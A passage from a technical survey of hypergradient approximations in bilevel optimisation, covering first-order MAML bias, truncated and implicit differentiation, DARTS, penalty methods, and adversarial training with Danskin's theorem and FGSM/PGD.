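The largest curvature, ‖H‖, is a good first measurement. Power iteration estimates it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian and rescaling the result to length 1. The factor by which each multiplication changes the vector's length approaches ‖H‖. A few dozen Hessian-vector products usually give a good enough estimate, without unrolling. Curvature changes during training, so it should be measured at several inner steps, both early and late in outer training. If αK‖H‖ is below about 0.1, the bias is unlikely to matter. If α‖H‖ is above 1, the sign may be wrong in some directions, and the obvious remedy is a smaller inner step size. These thresholds do not apply directly when the inner loop uses Adam, because every weight has its own effective step size.

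A more informative check is to compare the two gradients directly, by computing both on a sample of tasks with the same examples and random seeds, then recording their cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths. The comparison must use each gradient's average over the tasks. In the two-task example at θ = 0.3, the gradients agree in sign on each task, so every per-task cosine is 1, but their averages have opposite signs and a cosine of −1. If the exact gradient needs too much memory for the full model, a comparison on a smaller model or with a shorter inner loop can still show a serious disagreement.

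Likhosherstov and colleagues' method makes this comparison during training. It computes the exact gradient on at least 5% of outer steps in their experiments and keeps running averages of D² and V². Logging D²/V² shows whether the approximation is getting worse. But this ratio averages the squared error of individual tasks, so it does not distinguish errors that cancel between tasks from errors that add up.

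To check the first-order gradient without computing second derivatives, one can move the starting weights a short distance against the average first-order gradient, rerun the inner loops on the same tasks, and see whether the outer loss falls. If the loss rises even for very small moves, the first-order gradient points the wrong way. The comparison needs fixed seeds, because random differences between two inner loops can easily exceed the effect of a small move.

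When first-order training stops improving, continuing briefly with exact gradients helps to identify the cause. In the two-task example, this would move the starting weight from 0.5 towards 0.1 and lower the loss. If exact gradients do not help either, bias is probably not the limiting factor. Joint training followed by the same K adaptation steps is also a useful baseline, because a first-order method that does worse may have the sign problem seen at α = 0.12. Recording the loss separately for each task is useful too, since first-order MAML can give too little weight to tasks on which the inner loop makes slow progress.

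## Methods that recover part of the dropped term

Several methods compute part of the derivative that a stop-gradient discards, without the full cost of unrolling. A small example shows how much each one recovers. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, use one inner weight θ and one outer variable λ, with the losses

inner: (θ − λ)²

outer: λθ − 2λ + 1

When the inner loop converges, θ = λ and the outer objective is (λ − 1)², which is lowest at λ = 1. Its hypergradient, 2λ − 2, is the sum of a direct term, λ − 2, and an indirect term, λ, from the effect of λ on θ. A stop-gradient on the inner updates removes the indirect term, so training settles at λ = 2, where the exact hypergradient is still 2.

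### Backpropagating through the last few steps

Truncated backpropagation runs the whole inner loop but ends the backward pass after R steps instead of K. The result is

∂ℓ_out/∂λ + Σ B_tᵀ (I − αH_{t+1}) ⋯ (I − αH_{K−1}) g, summed over t = K − R, …, K − 1

The program stores R inner states and computes about R Hessian-vector products, however long the inner loop is.

Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, prove a bound on the error. Suppose the curvature of the inner loss is at least μ > 0 everywhere, and α is at most the inverse of the largest curvature. If M bounds the norm of the mixed second derivatives, the error is at most

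(1 − αμ)^R · M‖g‖/μ

so it shrinks exponentially with R, but slowly if some direction is almost flat. Near a converged inner optimum, truncation recovers a fraction 1 − (1 − αh)^R of the indirect term in a direction of curvature h:

| αh | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 41% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 39% |

In steep directions, the inner loop soon erases the earlier influence of λ, so nearly all of the remaining influence comes from the last few steps. By contrast, the first-order MAML gradient is accurate in flat directions and too large in steep ones. In the example above with α = 0.1, truncated backpropagation settles at λ = 1.67 for R = 1, 1.20 for R = 5 and 1.06 for R = 10.

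Truncation is useless if the starting weights are the only outer variable. They affect the outer loss only through the first inner step, so any R below K cuts that path and gives a gradient of zero. In their few-shot experiment, Shaban and colleagues instead trained a point and used a penalty to pull the weights towards it at every inner step.

When the outer loss does not contain λ directly, even R = 1 can lead to an exact stationary point. Shaban and colleagues prove this for noise-free problems with a locally strongly convex inner loss, enough inner steps and a small enough α. They also require that the indirect term be zero only when g is zero, which is possible only if there are at least as many outer variables as weights. A direct term can break the guarantee, as in the example. Training then stops where the direct and indirect terms cancel, and if truncation makes the indirect term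 too small, that point is not a true stationary point.

Backpropagating through a few steps is often enough in practice. Shaban and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,000 handwritten digits, half of them mislabelled, using 100 inner steps. Test accuracy was 87.5% with R = 1, 88.1% with R = 5 and 88.3% with full backpropagation, and R = 5 ran about twice as fast as full backpropagation. But with truncation, the exact hypergradient did not go to zero. The problem has 5,000 outer variables and 7,850 weights, so it does not meet the condition above.

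### Short-horizon bias

Truncation shortens only the backward pass. Shortening the inner loop itself saves more computation, but it changes the outer objective, and computing the gradient exactly does not correct this change.

Shaban and colleagues compared a 50-step inner loop with R = 1 to a one-step inner loop with its exact gradient, on Omniglot with one example per class. After 15,000 outer steps, the 50-step loop reached 97.7% accuracy and the one-step loop reached 96.6%. The one-step loop took a quarter as long per outer step, so the gap might be smaller if both had the same computing time.

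The damage can be much greater when the outer variable is a learning rate. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using a quadratic loss whose minimum moves randomly at each step to imitate minibatch noise. A high learning rate makes progress in flat directions but keeps the weights fluctuating in steep ones. Lowering the rate removes the fluctuation and reduces the loss within a few steps, but it also slows progress in flat directions, and the effect of that on the loss appears only later.

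In a two-dimensional example, the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. The location of the minimum varies with variance 1 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one. The mean squared distance from the average minimum is initially 0.1 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one. A learning rate of 0.1 gives the lowest expected loss after one step. The table compares this rate with a schedule that starts ten times higher, showing how far the expected loss is above its minimum under each. This difference starts at 0.55.

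| Learning rate | After 1 step | After 200 steps | After 220 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 1 for 200 steps, then 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The higher rate still looks worse after 200 steps, and its benefit appears only once the rate drops. Choosing the best rate at every step would worsen the problem, because the rate that is best for a single step keeps falling as the parameters settle along the steep direction.

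Wu and colleagues found the same bias in neural networks, where gradient-based tuning with a 100-step horizon chose learning rates that were too low by orders of magnitude. In their quadratic model, the bias disappears if the gradients contain no noise or if the curvature and noise are the same in every direction.

Learned loss functions have a similar problem. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Online Loss Function Learning*, point out that most methods fit the loss function to the first few training steps and then keep it fixed, which favours functions that work well early and badly late. Their method instead adjusts the loss function after every weight update, by differentiating through that one update. Networks trained this way did better than those trained with cross-entropy or a fixed learned loss. However, the objective still measures only the effect of a single update, so the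 method would miss a trade-off like the one in the table.

### Differentiating the inner optimum

If the inner loop converges, its result does not depend on the individual steps, and the program can differentiate the optimum directly. At the optimum θ* the inner gradient is zero for every λ. Differentiating that condition gives

H · dθ*/dλ + ∇²_{θλ}ℓ_in = 0

and therefore the hypergradient

∂ℓ_out/∂λ − (∇²_{θλ}ℓ_in)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

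This method, called implicit differentiation, needs only the final weights and solves the linear system Hq = g instead of inverting H. In the example, H is 2, the mixed derivative is −2 and g is λ, so the formula gives the correct indirect term, λ.

Implicit differentiation cannot tune the learning rate, because the optimum does not depend on how the inner loop reaches it. For the same reason, the starting weights have no influence on an isolated minimum as long as they lead to it. Rajeswaran and colleagues restore that influence in their method, implicit MAML, by changing the inner problem to

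minimise over θ: ℓ_in(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − φ‖²

The penalty keeps the adapted weights near φ, and the hypergradient becomes

(I + H/ρ)⁻¹ g

In a direction of curvature h, this multiplies g by ρ/(ρ + h), while the first-order gradient multiplies it by 1. If the inner loss is convex, ρ/(ρ + h) is positive, so the first-order gradient cannot have the wrong sign on a quadratic task, whereas it can after an inner step that overshoots. The first-order gradient is still biased when averaged over tasks. For the two tasks from the previous section, with curvatures 1 and 9 and targets 0 and 1, implicit MAML with ρ = 1 settles at 0.26 and its first-order version at 0.64.

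Rajeswaran and colleagues solve the linear system with the conjugate gradient method, which needs one Hessian-vector product per iteration and no stored inner states. On a regression problem with a known answer, two iterations left a small error and five removed it. For a converged inner loop with condition number κ, Shaban and colleagues give the error after R iterations as proportional to (1 − 1/√κ)^R, compared with (1 − 1/κ)^R for truncated backpropagation. With κ = 100 and R = 20, these factors are 0.12 and 0.82. But they prefer truncation when the inner loop has not converged, because the error of implicit differentiation is then uncontrolled and the result may not be a descent direction.

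Implicit MAML closed most of the gap between first-order and exact MAML where that gap was large. On Omniglot with 20 classes and one example of each, it reached 94.5% accuracy with gradient descent in the inner loop and 96.2% with a second-order inner optimiser, compared with 95.8% for exact MAML and 89.4% for first-order MAML. Rajeswaran and colleagues took the last two figures from earlier papers, so some of the difference may come from other training settings. On MiniImagenet, where first-order MAML was nearly as accurate as exact MAML, the implicit method's accuracies of 49.0% and 49.3% were within the margin of error of both.

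### Replacing the inverse Hessian by a series

The Neumann series is an alternative to conjugate gradient:

H⁻¹ = α[ I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + … ]

The series converges if every curvature is positive and below 2/α. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) keeps the first R terms and shows that this equals backpropagation through R inner steps that start at the optimum, where every inner-step Jacobian is the same. The table of recovered fractions therefore also applies here. Every factor in the series is evaluated at the final weights, so memory use does not grow with R.

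Keeping only the first term replaces H⁻¹ by αI, a multiple of the identity. The hypergradient becomes

∂ℓ_out/∂λ − α(∇²_{θλ}ℓ_in)ᵀ g

This treats every direction as if it had curvature 1/α, so it gives flat directions too little weight relative to steep ones. If there is no direct term, the outer step size can compensate for α, and only the relative weights are wrong. With a direct term, α also affects where training settles. FAST-BAT, an adversarial training method covered in the next section, makes a similar simplification.

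For implicit MAML, the corresponding series is I − H/ρ + H²/ρ² − …, which converges if the largest curvature is below ρ. Keeping only the first term gives the first-order gradient g.

Lorraine and colleagues measured how much the later terms contribute. Their outer variable was the 6,659 parameters of a network trained to alter training images so that an image classifier would learn better from them.

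| Approximation | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| No training of the outer variable | 92.6% |
| Multiple of the identity | 94.1% |
| Three Neumann terms | 94.6% |
| Unrolling three steps | 94.7% |

The multiple of the identity gave three quarters of the gain that three Neumann terms gave. Conjugate gradient was unstable and did no better than the identity. It requires positive curvature in every direction, which a deep network's loss rarely has. The penalty in implicit MAML adds ρ to the curvature in every direction, which may be why conjugate gradient worked for Rajeswaran and colleagues.

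The number of outer variables hardly affects the running time. Lorraine and colleagues tuned 1.7 million regularisation settings of a language model in the time it took to tune seven. The extra settings improved test perplexity only slightly, from 66.4 to 66.1 (lower is better).

### Skewed estimates

With large datasets, a program estimates each Hessian-vector product from a new minibatch, so the later Neumann terms are products of random matrices. The usual analyses cover the bias from cutting off the series and the variance from the minibatches. *Your Hypergradient is Skewed* (Bohne, Kazantsev and colleagues, 2026) identified skewness as a further source of error. Mislabelled examples, outliers or rare classes can make the noise in the Hessian asymmetric, so that errors in one direction may be rarer but much larger than errors in the other. Averaging over a batch suppresses this asymmetry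 in an ordinary gradient, but multiplying the random matrices can amplify it. The resulting error grows with the number of terms when the inner problem is poorly conditioned.

Their remedy pairs each random factor with a mirror image. For two factors with true value a and errors δ₁ and δ₂, the average of the two products is

½[ (a + δ₁)(a + δ₂) + (a − δ₁)(a − δ₂) ] = a² + δ₁δ₂

so the terms with a single error cancel. In longer products, all terms with an odd number of errors cancel. Exact cancellation requires the true Hessian as the centre of the mirroring. In practice Bohne and colleagues use an estimate from a batch four times as large, which they update periodically. The mirrored product also requires extra Hessian-vector products.

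On four tasks with 20 random seeds each, the method reduced the loss by 4 to 25% compared with the best alternative. It gave no improvement in a control experiment with symmetric noise, which supports the explanation. The first Neumann term contains no random Hessian, so the multiple of the identity avoids this noise but has a larger bias.

### Differences between gradients

A program can also estimate second derivatives by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

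Hv ≈ [ ∇ℓ_in(θ + εv) − ∇ℓ_in(θ − εv) ] / (2ε)

This estimate takes two ordinary gradients and does not require software that differentiates twice. Third derivatives distort the result if ε is too large, and rounding errors dominate if ε is too small, because the program then subtracts two almost equal vectors. SEAM, a fine-tuning resistance method described in a later section, uses an estimate of this kind.

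DARTS applies the idea to architecture search. Its outer variable λ contains a number for each candidate operation, such as a convolution or a pooling step, on each connection in the network. During the search, each connection computes a mixture of all its candidate operations, weighted according to λ. At the end, DARTS keeps only the operations with the largest weights and trains the resulting network from scratch.

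Training to convergence for every architecture would take far too long, so the program alternates between one update of λ and one update of the weights. To update λ, it looks one training step ahead, to θ′ = θ − α∇ℓ_in(θ, λ), and uses

∂ℓ_out/∂λ − α(∇²_{θλ}ℓ_in)ᵀ g′

where the outer derivatives are those at θ′ and g′ is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights. The mixed term comes from a finite difference:

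(∇²_{θλ}ℓ_in)ᵀ g′ ≈ [ ∂ℓ_in/∂λ at θ + εg′ − ∂ℓ_in/∂λ at θ − εg′ ] / (2ε)

Liu and colleagues choose ε so that each shift has length 0.01. They call this version second-order. Their first-order version is the direct-term rule, because it sets the lookahead step to zero, which leaves only the direct term at the current weights.

| | First-order | Second-order | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test error | 3.00% ± 0.14 | 2.76% ± 0.09 | 3.29% ± 0.15 |
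| CIFAR-10, search time in GPU days | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Penn Treebank, test perplexity | 57.6 | 55.7 | 59.4 |
| Penn Treebank, search time in GPU days | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The search times are roughly proportional to the number of gradients computed. Each update of λ and the weights takes two gradients in the first-order version and five in the second-order version, which needs one more for the lookahead and two more for the finite difference. On CIFAR-10, the second-order search took 2.7 times as long.

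The accuracy gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues ran each search four times and kept the best architecture. The margins for CIFAR-10 come from retraining that one architecture, so they do not measure how much the result varies between searches.

The second-order version is also far from the exact hypergradient. Near the inner optimum it is the one-term Neumann approximation, so the experiment does not show how well full unrolling would work. In the example at the start of this section, a lookahead step of 0.1 leads to λ = 1.67. A step of 0.5 gives the correct answer, λ = 1, because it happens to solve the inner problem in one update.

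### Penalty and value-function methods

Another group of methods, called "fully first-order", uses only gradients but can still approach the true hypergradient. Unlike first-order MAML, these methods stop the gradient only where the missing term is zero, and they recover the effect of second derivatives by comparing two sets of trained weights.

Let ℓ*(λ) be the lowest inner loss for a given λ, called the value function. Minimising the outer loss at the inner optimum is the same as

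minimise over λ and θ: ℓ_out(θ, λ), subject to ℓ_in(θ, λ) − ℓ*(λ) ≤ 0

The constraint allows only weights that minimise the inner loss. By the chain rule, the derivative of ℓ* is

∂ℓ_in/∂λ + (dθ*/dλ)ᵀ ∇ℓ_in, at θ*

and the second term vanishes because ∇ℓ_in is zero at the optimum. This result is called Danskin's theorem. It makes a stop-gradient on θ* exact for the value function, though not for the outer loss, whose gradient at θ* is generally not zero.

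Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, turn the constraint into a penalty with a multiplier γ. They train two sets of weights. One set, θ*, minimises the inner loss, and the other, θ_γ, minimises ℓ_out + γℓ_in. The gradient for λ is

∂ℓ_out/∂λ at θ_γ + γ[ ∂ℓ_in/∂λ at θ_γ − ∂ℓ_in/∂λ at θ* ]

For large γ the outer loss pulls θ_γ only slightly away from θ*, by about −H⁻¹g/γ. The difference in brackets is the mixed derivative times this displacement. Multiplying by γ therefore gives approximately

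−(∇²_{θλ}ℓ_in)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

which is the indirect term from implicit differentiation. In the example, the penalty gradient is 2λ − 2 − λ/(2γ), so training settles at 1.33 for γ = 1, at 1.03 for γ = 10 and at 1.003 for γ = 100.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the error is at most C/γ, where C is a constant that depends on the problem, if the inner loss is strongly convex and γ is large enough. A large γ also amplifies the noise in the difference and forces smaller steps, so they start with a small γ and increase it during training. The number of steps needed to bring the squared length of the true hypergradient below a tolerance is proportional to tolerance^(−1.5) without noise and tolerance^(−3.5) with noise in both losses, up to logarithmic factors. By these bounds, a tolerance ten times smaller takes about 30 times as many steps without noise and 3,000 times as many with it. These guarantees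 are no better than those of second-order methods, but the method outperformed second-order methods in an experiment with mislabelled digits.

BOME, the method of Ye and colleagues, sets the multiplier to the smallest value that still reduces the constraint violation at a set rate. At each outer step, it runs ten inner steps from the current weights, treats the result as a constant in place of θ*, and then updates θ and λ together. The convergence proof assumes that a small inner gradient implies a nearly minimal inner loss, but not that the inner loss is convex. A second version makes the first assumption only around each local minimum.

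Ye and colleagues tested BOME on continual learning, where a network learns a sequence of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. On variants of a handwritten-digit task, BOME's final accuracy was 80.7%, against 78.4% for unrolling. On a sequence of image-classification tasks, the two were about equal. The number of inner steps made little difference in their tests, and a single step often worked well, although the theory requires more. BOME continues from the current weights at each outer step, so progress on the inner problem can accumulate.

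For starting weights, Chayti and Jaggi developed a first-order variant of MAML that has convergence guarantees. It uses the penalised inner problem of implicit MAML and adds a small multiple ν of the outer loss:

θ_ν = the minimiser of νℓ_out(θ) + ℓ_in(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − φ‖²

The exact hypergradient is −ρ times the derivative of θ_ν at ν = 0. The program estimates it by solving the inner problem twice, in one of two ways:

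forward: −ρ(θ_ν − θ_0)/ν

symmetric: −ρ(θ_ν − θ_{−ν})/(2ν)

For this problem, the penalty formula with γ = 1/ν gives the forward estimate. Like Reptile, the method uses a displacement of the weights as a gradient. Reptile uses the displacement from the starting weights to the adapted weights, while this method uses the shift in the adapted weights caused by the outer loss.

A smaller ν reduces the error of the finite difference but magnifies any error in solving the inner problem. If each solution is accurate to within δ, the forward estimate has an error of order ν + δ/ν. This error is smallest when ν is about δ^(1/2), which makes it of order δ^(1/2). The symmetric estimate has an error of order ν² + δ/ν, which a suitable ν reduces to order δ^(2/3). With δ = 10⁻⁶, these errors are of order 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, ignoring problem-dependent constants. The bias of both estimates therefore shrinks as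 the inner solver improves, whereas the bias of first-order MAML remains.

### Costs and remaining errors

Implicit, penalty and value-function methods approximate the hypergradient at an inner optimum. If the outer objective measures the weights after a small, fixed number of steps K, these methods solve a different problem even when their approximation is exact. Truncated backpropagation keeps the K-step objective.

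The table lists the work needed beyond K inner gradients and one outer gradient, excluding products with the mixed derivatives. HVP means Hessian-vector product, and the memory figures exclude the outer variable.

| Method | Memory | Extra work per outer step | Main assumptions | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated backpropagation | R inner states | about R HVPs | λ acts during the last R steps; positive curvature | of order (1 − αμ)^R |
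| Implicit, conjugate gradient | constant | R HVPs | converged inner loop; positive curvature | inner error, plus order (1 − 1/√κ)^R |
| Implicit, Neumann series | constant | R − 1 HVPs | converged inner loop; curvature between 0 and 2/α | inner error, plus order (1 − αμ)^R; skewed noise with minibatches |
| DARTS, second-order | constant | 3 gradients | weights stay close to the inner optimum | as for one Neumann term, plus finite-difference error |
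| Penalty (Kwon and colleagues) | two sets of weights | about 2K gradients | strongly convex inner loss | at most C/γ, plus inner error |
| BOME (Ye and colleagues) | two sets of weights | 2 gradients | small inner gradient implies nearly minimal loss | shrinks with more inner steps and smaller outer steps |
| Perturbed MAML (Chayti and Jaggi) | two sets of adapted weights | about 2K gradients (forward) or 3K (symmetric) | H + ρI invertible; accurate inner solutions | order δ^(1/2) or δ^(2/3) |

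## Adversarial training against perturbed inputs and weights

If the inner loop maximises the same loss that the outer loop minimises, the derivative that a stop-gradient discards shrinks to zero as the inner loop approaches its maximum. The best-known example in this large class of problems is adversarial training, which makes a network robust to inputs that an attacker has altered.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that recognised 99.2% of handwritten digits. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 6.4%. They write the task of preventing this as

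minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and S the set of perturbations the attacker may use. S is usually a box that limits the change in every pixel to at most ε. The network's weights θ are now the outer variable, and the inner loop changes δ.

The usual inner loop is projected gradient descent (PGD), which performs gradient ascent here. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any pixel outside the box back to its edge. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The program then takes one step on the weights, treating the perturbed images as ordinary training data. This is the direct-term rule from the section on first-order MAML, because the gradient includes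 the direct effect of θ on the loss but not the effect of θ on δ.

Seven attack steps and one weight update take about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. All the extra computation comes from the attack steps, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out. Its method avoids them by penalising the network's response to a fixed set of directions that the network amplifies most.

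### Danskin's theorem

Write ℓ(θ, δ) for the loss on one perturbed image and F(θ) for its maximum over S. Danskin's theorem assumes that S is closed and bounded and that the gradient of ℓ with respect to θ exists and is continuous in both arguments. If only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇F(θ) = ∂ℓ/∂θ at (θ, δ*)

so the exact gradient of the worst-case loss contains no derivative of δ*.

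The chain rule also gives a second term, (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂δ, but every pixel contributes zero to it. If a pixel's perturbation lies inside the box, its part of ∂ℓ/∂δ is zero, as with the value function in the previous section. In practice many pixels are at the edge of the box, where the loss would still rise if they could go further. A slight change in the weights leaves those pixels at the edge, so their part of dδ*/dθ is zero.

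A small example shows what happens before the search reaches the maximum. Let

ℓ(θ, δ) = θδ − ½δ²

with no limit on δ. The maximum is at δ = θ, the worst-case loss is ½θ², and its gradient is θ. Gradient ascent from δ = 0 with step size 0.5 moves δ to 0.5θ and then to 0.75θ. The first-order gradient is ∂ℓ/∂θ = δ, which is 0.75θ after two steps. Unrolling differentiates the loss that the two steps actually reach, 0.46875θ², and gives 0.9375θ.

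With step size α and K steps, the first-order gradient falls short of the true gradient by θ(1 − α)^K, and the unrolled gradient falls short by θ(1 − α)^{2K}.

| Inner steps, α = 0.5 | First-order gradient | Unrolled gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5θ | 0.75θ |
| 2 | 0.75θ | 0.9375θ |
| 4 | 0.9375θ | 0.9961θ |
| 8 | 0.9961θ | 0.99998θ |

Unrolling K steps gives the same gradient as running 2K steps and stopping the gradient. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, prove the same equivalence for least-squares problems. Their results are for an inner minimum, but changing the sign of the loss extends them to a maximum.

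More generally, suppose the inner loss is strongly convex and each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most κ < 1. After K steps, the error of the first-order gradient is of order κ^K, and that of the unrolled gradient is of order Kκ^{2K}. Implicit differentiation also has roughly the square of the first-order error, but requires solving a linear system.

The smaller error does not necessarily justify unrolling. According to Ablin and colleagues, computing an unrolled gradient takes two to three times as long as running the inner loop alone. In the same time, a program could run two to three times as many inner steps and stop the gradient, which gives an error at least as small and does not require storing the inner states. When they computed averages of probability distributions, unrolling was more accurate for a given number of inner steps, but the first-order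 gradient reached a given accuracy sooner.

If there is enough memory, unrolling is preferable when the inner loop converges more slowly than geometrically. Unrolling also helps when the inner gradients are noisy and the inner step size α stays constant. The first-order error then levels off at a value proportional to √α and the unrolled error at one proportional to α, so extra inner steps cannot eliminate the difference.

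### Stopping the search early

The attacks used in training stop after a few steps, long before they reach a maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply in that case, although training still produces networks that resist the kind of attack they were trained on. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the outer gradient can be misleading when the perturbation is far from optimal.

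In the example above, stopping the search early only slows training, because the first-order gradient is still zero at the correct solution, θ = 0. This depends on where the search starts. If it starts at δ = 1 and takes two steps, the first-order gradient is 0.75θ + 0.25 and training settles at θ = −0.33, while the unrolled gradient is 0.9375θ + 0.0625 and training settles at θ = −0.07. More inner steps bring both points closer to zero.

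A neural network's loss also has many local maxima, and PGD finds only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points per image on several images. The maxima were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that a typical run finds a perturbation nearly as harmful as any that other gradient-based attacks would find, although rare, much worse perturbations could still exist. For a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues apply the theorem to a smaller region where that maximum is global, so the outer step lowers the loss in that region but not necessarily elsewhere in the box.

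### Several equally bad perturbations

Many distant maxima with similar losses are reassuring about the strength of the attack, but they weaken the argument for the gradient. If several perturbations attain the maximum, Danskin's theorem gives only the rate at which F changes when the weights move in a direction h:

F′(θ; h) = max over all maximising δ of h · ∂ℓ/∂θ

Mądry and colleagues concluded that moving along the negative gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. The proof by Mądry and colleagues shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but when there are several maximisers, moving the opposite way may not lower it.

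Cevher's talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a counterexample in which a gradient step with the perturbation held fixed raises the worst-case loss. Let ℓ = θδ, where θ is the parameter and the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0. There, every δ gives a loss of zero, so the inner search may return δ = 1, which makes the gradient with respect to θ equal to 1. The outer step then makes θ negative, and the worst-case loss rises.

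The same problem can occur away from the minimum. Suppose two perturbations are equally harmful, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). A small step against the first gradient lowers the first loss at a rate of 10 but raises the second at a rate of 8, so the maximum rises. A small step along (−1, 0) lowers both losses.

The general solution is to move against the shortest weighted average of the maximisers' gradients. If ℓ is convex in the weights, the set of all such averages is exactly the set of subgradients of F, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states in its version of the theorem. In the counterexample, this set includes zero, which correctly indicates that θ = 0 is the minimum. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, approximates the best direction from a finite set of adversarial examples,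 as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains.

On CIFAR-10, this method made networks robust faster than PGD did early in training, and it was more stable. But Latorre and colleagues also report that PGD still does better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, a common combination that their theory does not cover. The counterexample therefore refutes the general guarantee, but it does not show that the usual gradient does serious harm in practice. Minibatches may help because they average gradients over many images, and random starts can select a different maximiser each time training returns to an image.

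### An attacker with a different loss

Danskin's theorem also requires the inner and outer losses to be the same. Suppose the inner loop still maximises θδ − ½δ², but the outer loss is θδ. At the inner optimum δ = θ, the outer loss is θ² and its true gradient is 2θ. Stopping the gradient gives θ, half the true value, and more inner steps do not correct it. Ablin and colleagues note that in bilevel problems generally, when the losses differ, the first-order gradient does not converge to the true gradient, and the error of the unrolled gradient no longer scales with the square of the inner loop's error.

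In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue for deliberately giving the attacker a different loss from the developer's. Both would ideally use the number of mistakes, but this has no useful gradient. Adversarial training therefore replaces it with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the number of mistakes. It makes sense for the developer to lower this bound because doing so limits the number of mistakes, but raising it does not guarantee that the attacker causes one.

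Suppose one perturbation gives probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others. The cross-entropy is 0.92, and the network still classifies the input correctly. Another perturbation gives 0.45 for the correct class and 0.50 for a wrong one. The cross-entropy is only 0.80, but the network misclassifies the input. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation.

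Robey and colleagues instead let the attacker maximise how far a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's, trying each wrong class in turn. The developer still minimises cross-entropy. In Cevher's learning curves, this method avoided robust overfitting, a decline in robustness on test images late in training.

With two classes, cross-entropy always rises with the attacker's score difference, so the same perturbation maximises both and the stop-gradient is still exact. With more classes, the stop-gradient generally drops a nonzero term from the gradient. Training that simulates a fine-tuning attacker, which the next section covers, also has different inner and outer losses.

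### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single inner step, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Each update therefore needs two gradient computations instead of eight. Mądry and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks, with FGSM and with seven-step PGD. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

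| Network | Training | No attack | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to the stronger attack, and they classified FGSM-perturbed images better than unperturbed ones. Later work calls this kind of failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses, often within a short stretch of training, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high.

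The missing gradient term does not explain the collapse. PGD training also stops the gradient at the perturbation, yet both PGD-trained networks kept more than 40% accuracy. FGSM also uses only the sign of each entry of the input gradient. A slight change in the weights does not change the sign, so the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights is zero, except where an entry of the gradient is exactly zero. Unrolling FGSM would therefore give the same gradient that one-step training uses. The same applies to PGD with sign steps.

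The weak inner search is a better explanation. Mądry and colleagues suggest that FGSM produces a limited set of examples, to which the network can overfit. Training penalizes the loss only at the one point in the box that FGSM reaches, so the loss can stay high elsewhere. For small ε, the loss is often close to linear within the box, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable choice for training.

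Two common fast methods improve the single-step search directly. FAST-AT starts the step from a random point in the box. FAST-AT-GA also penalises differences in direction between the network's input gradients at nearby points, which keeps the loss close to linear so that a single step remains effective.

### FAST-BAT and the gradient through the attack

FAST-BAT removes the sign, so that the perturbation changes smoothly with the weights and the missing term is no longer zero. Starting from a perturbation z, its inner problem is

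maximise over δ in S: ∇_δℓ(θ, z) · (δ − z) − (ρ/2)‖δ − z‖²

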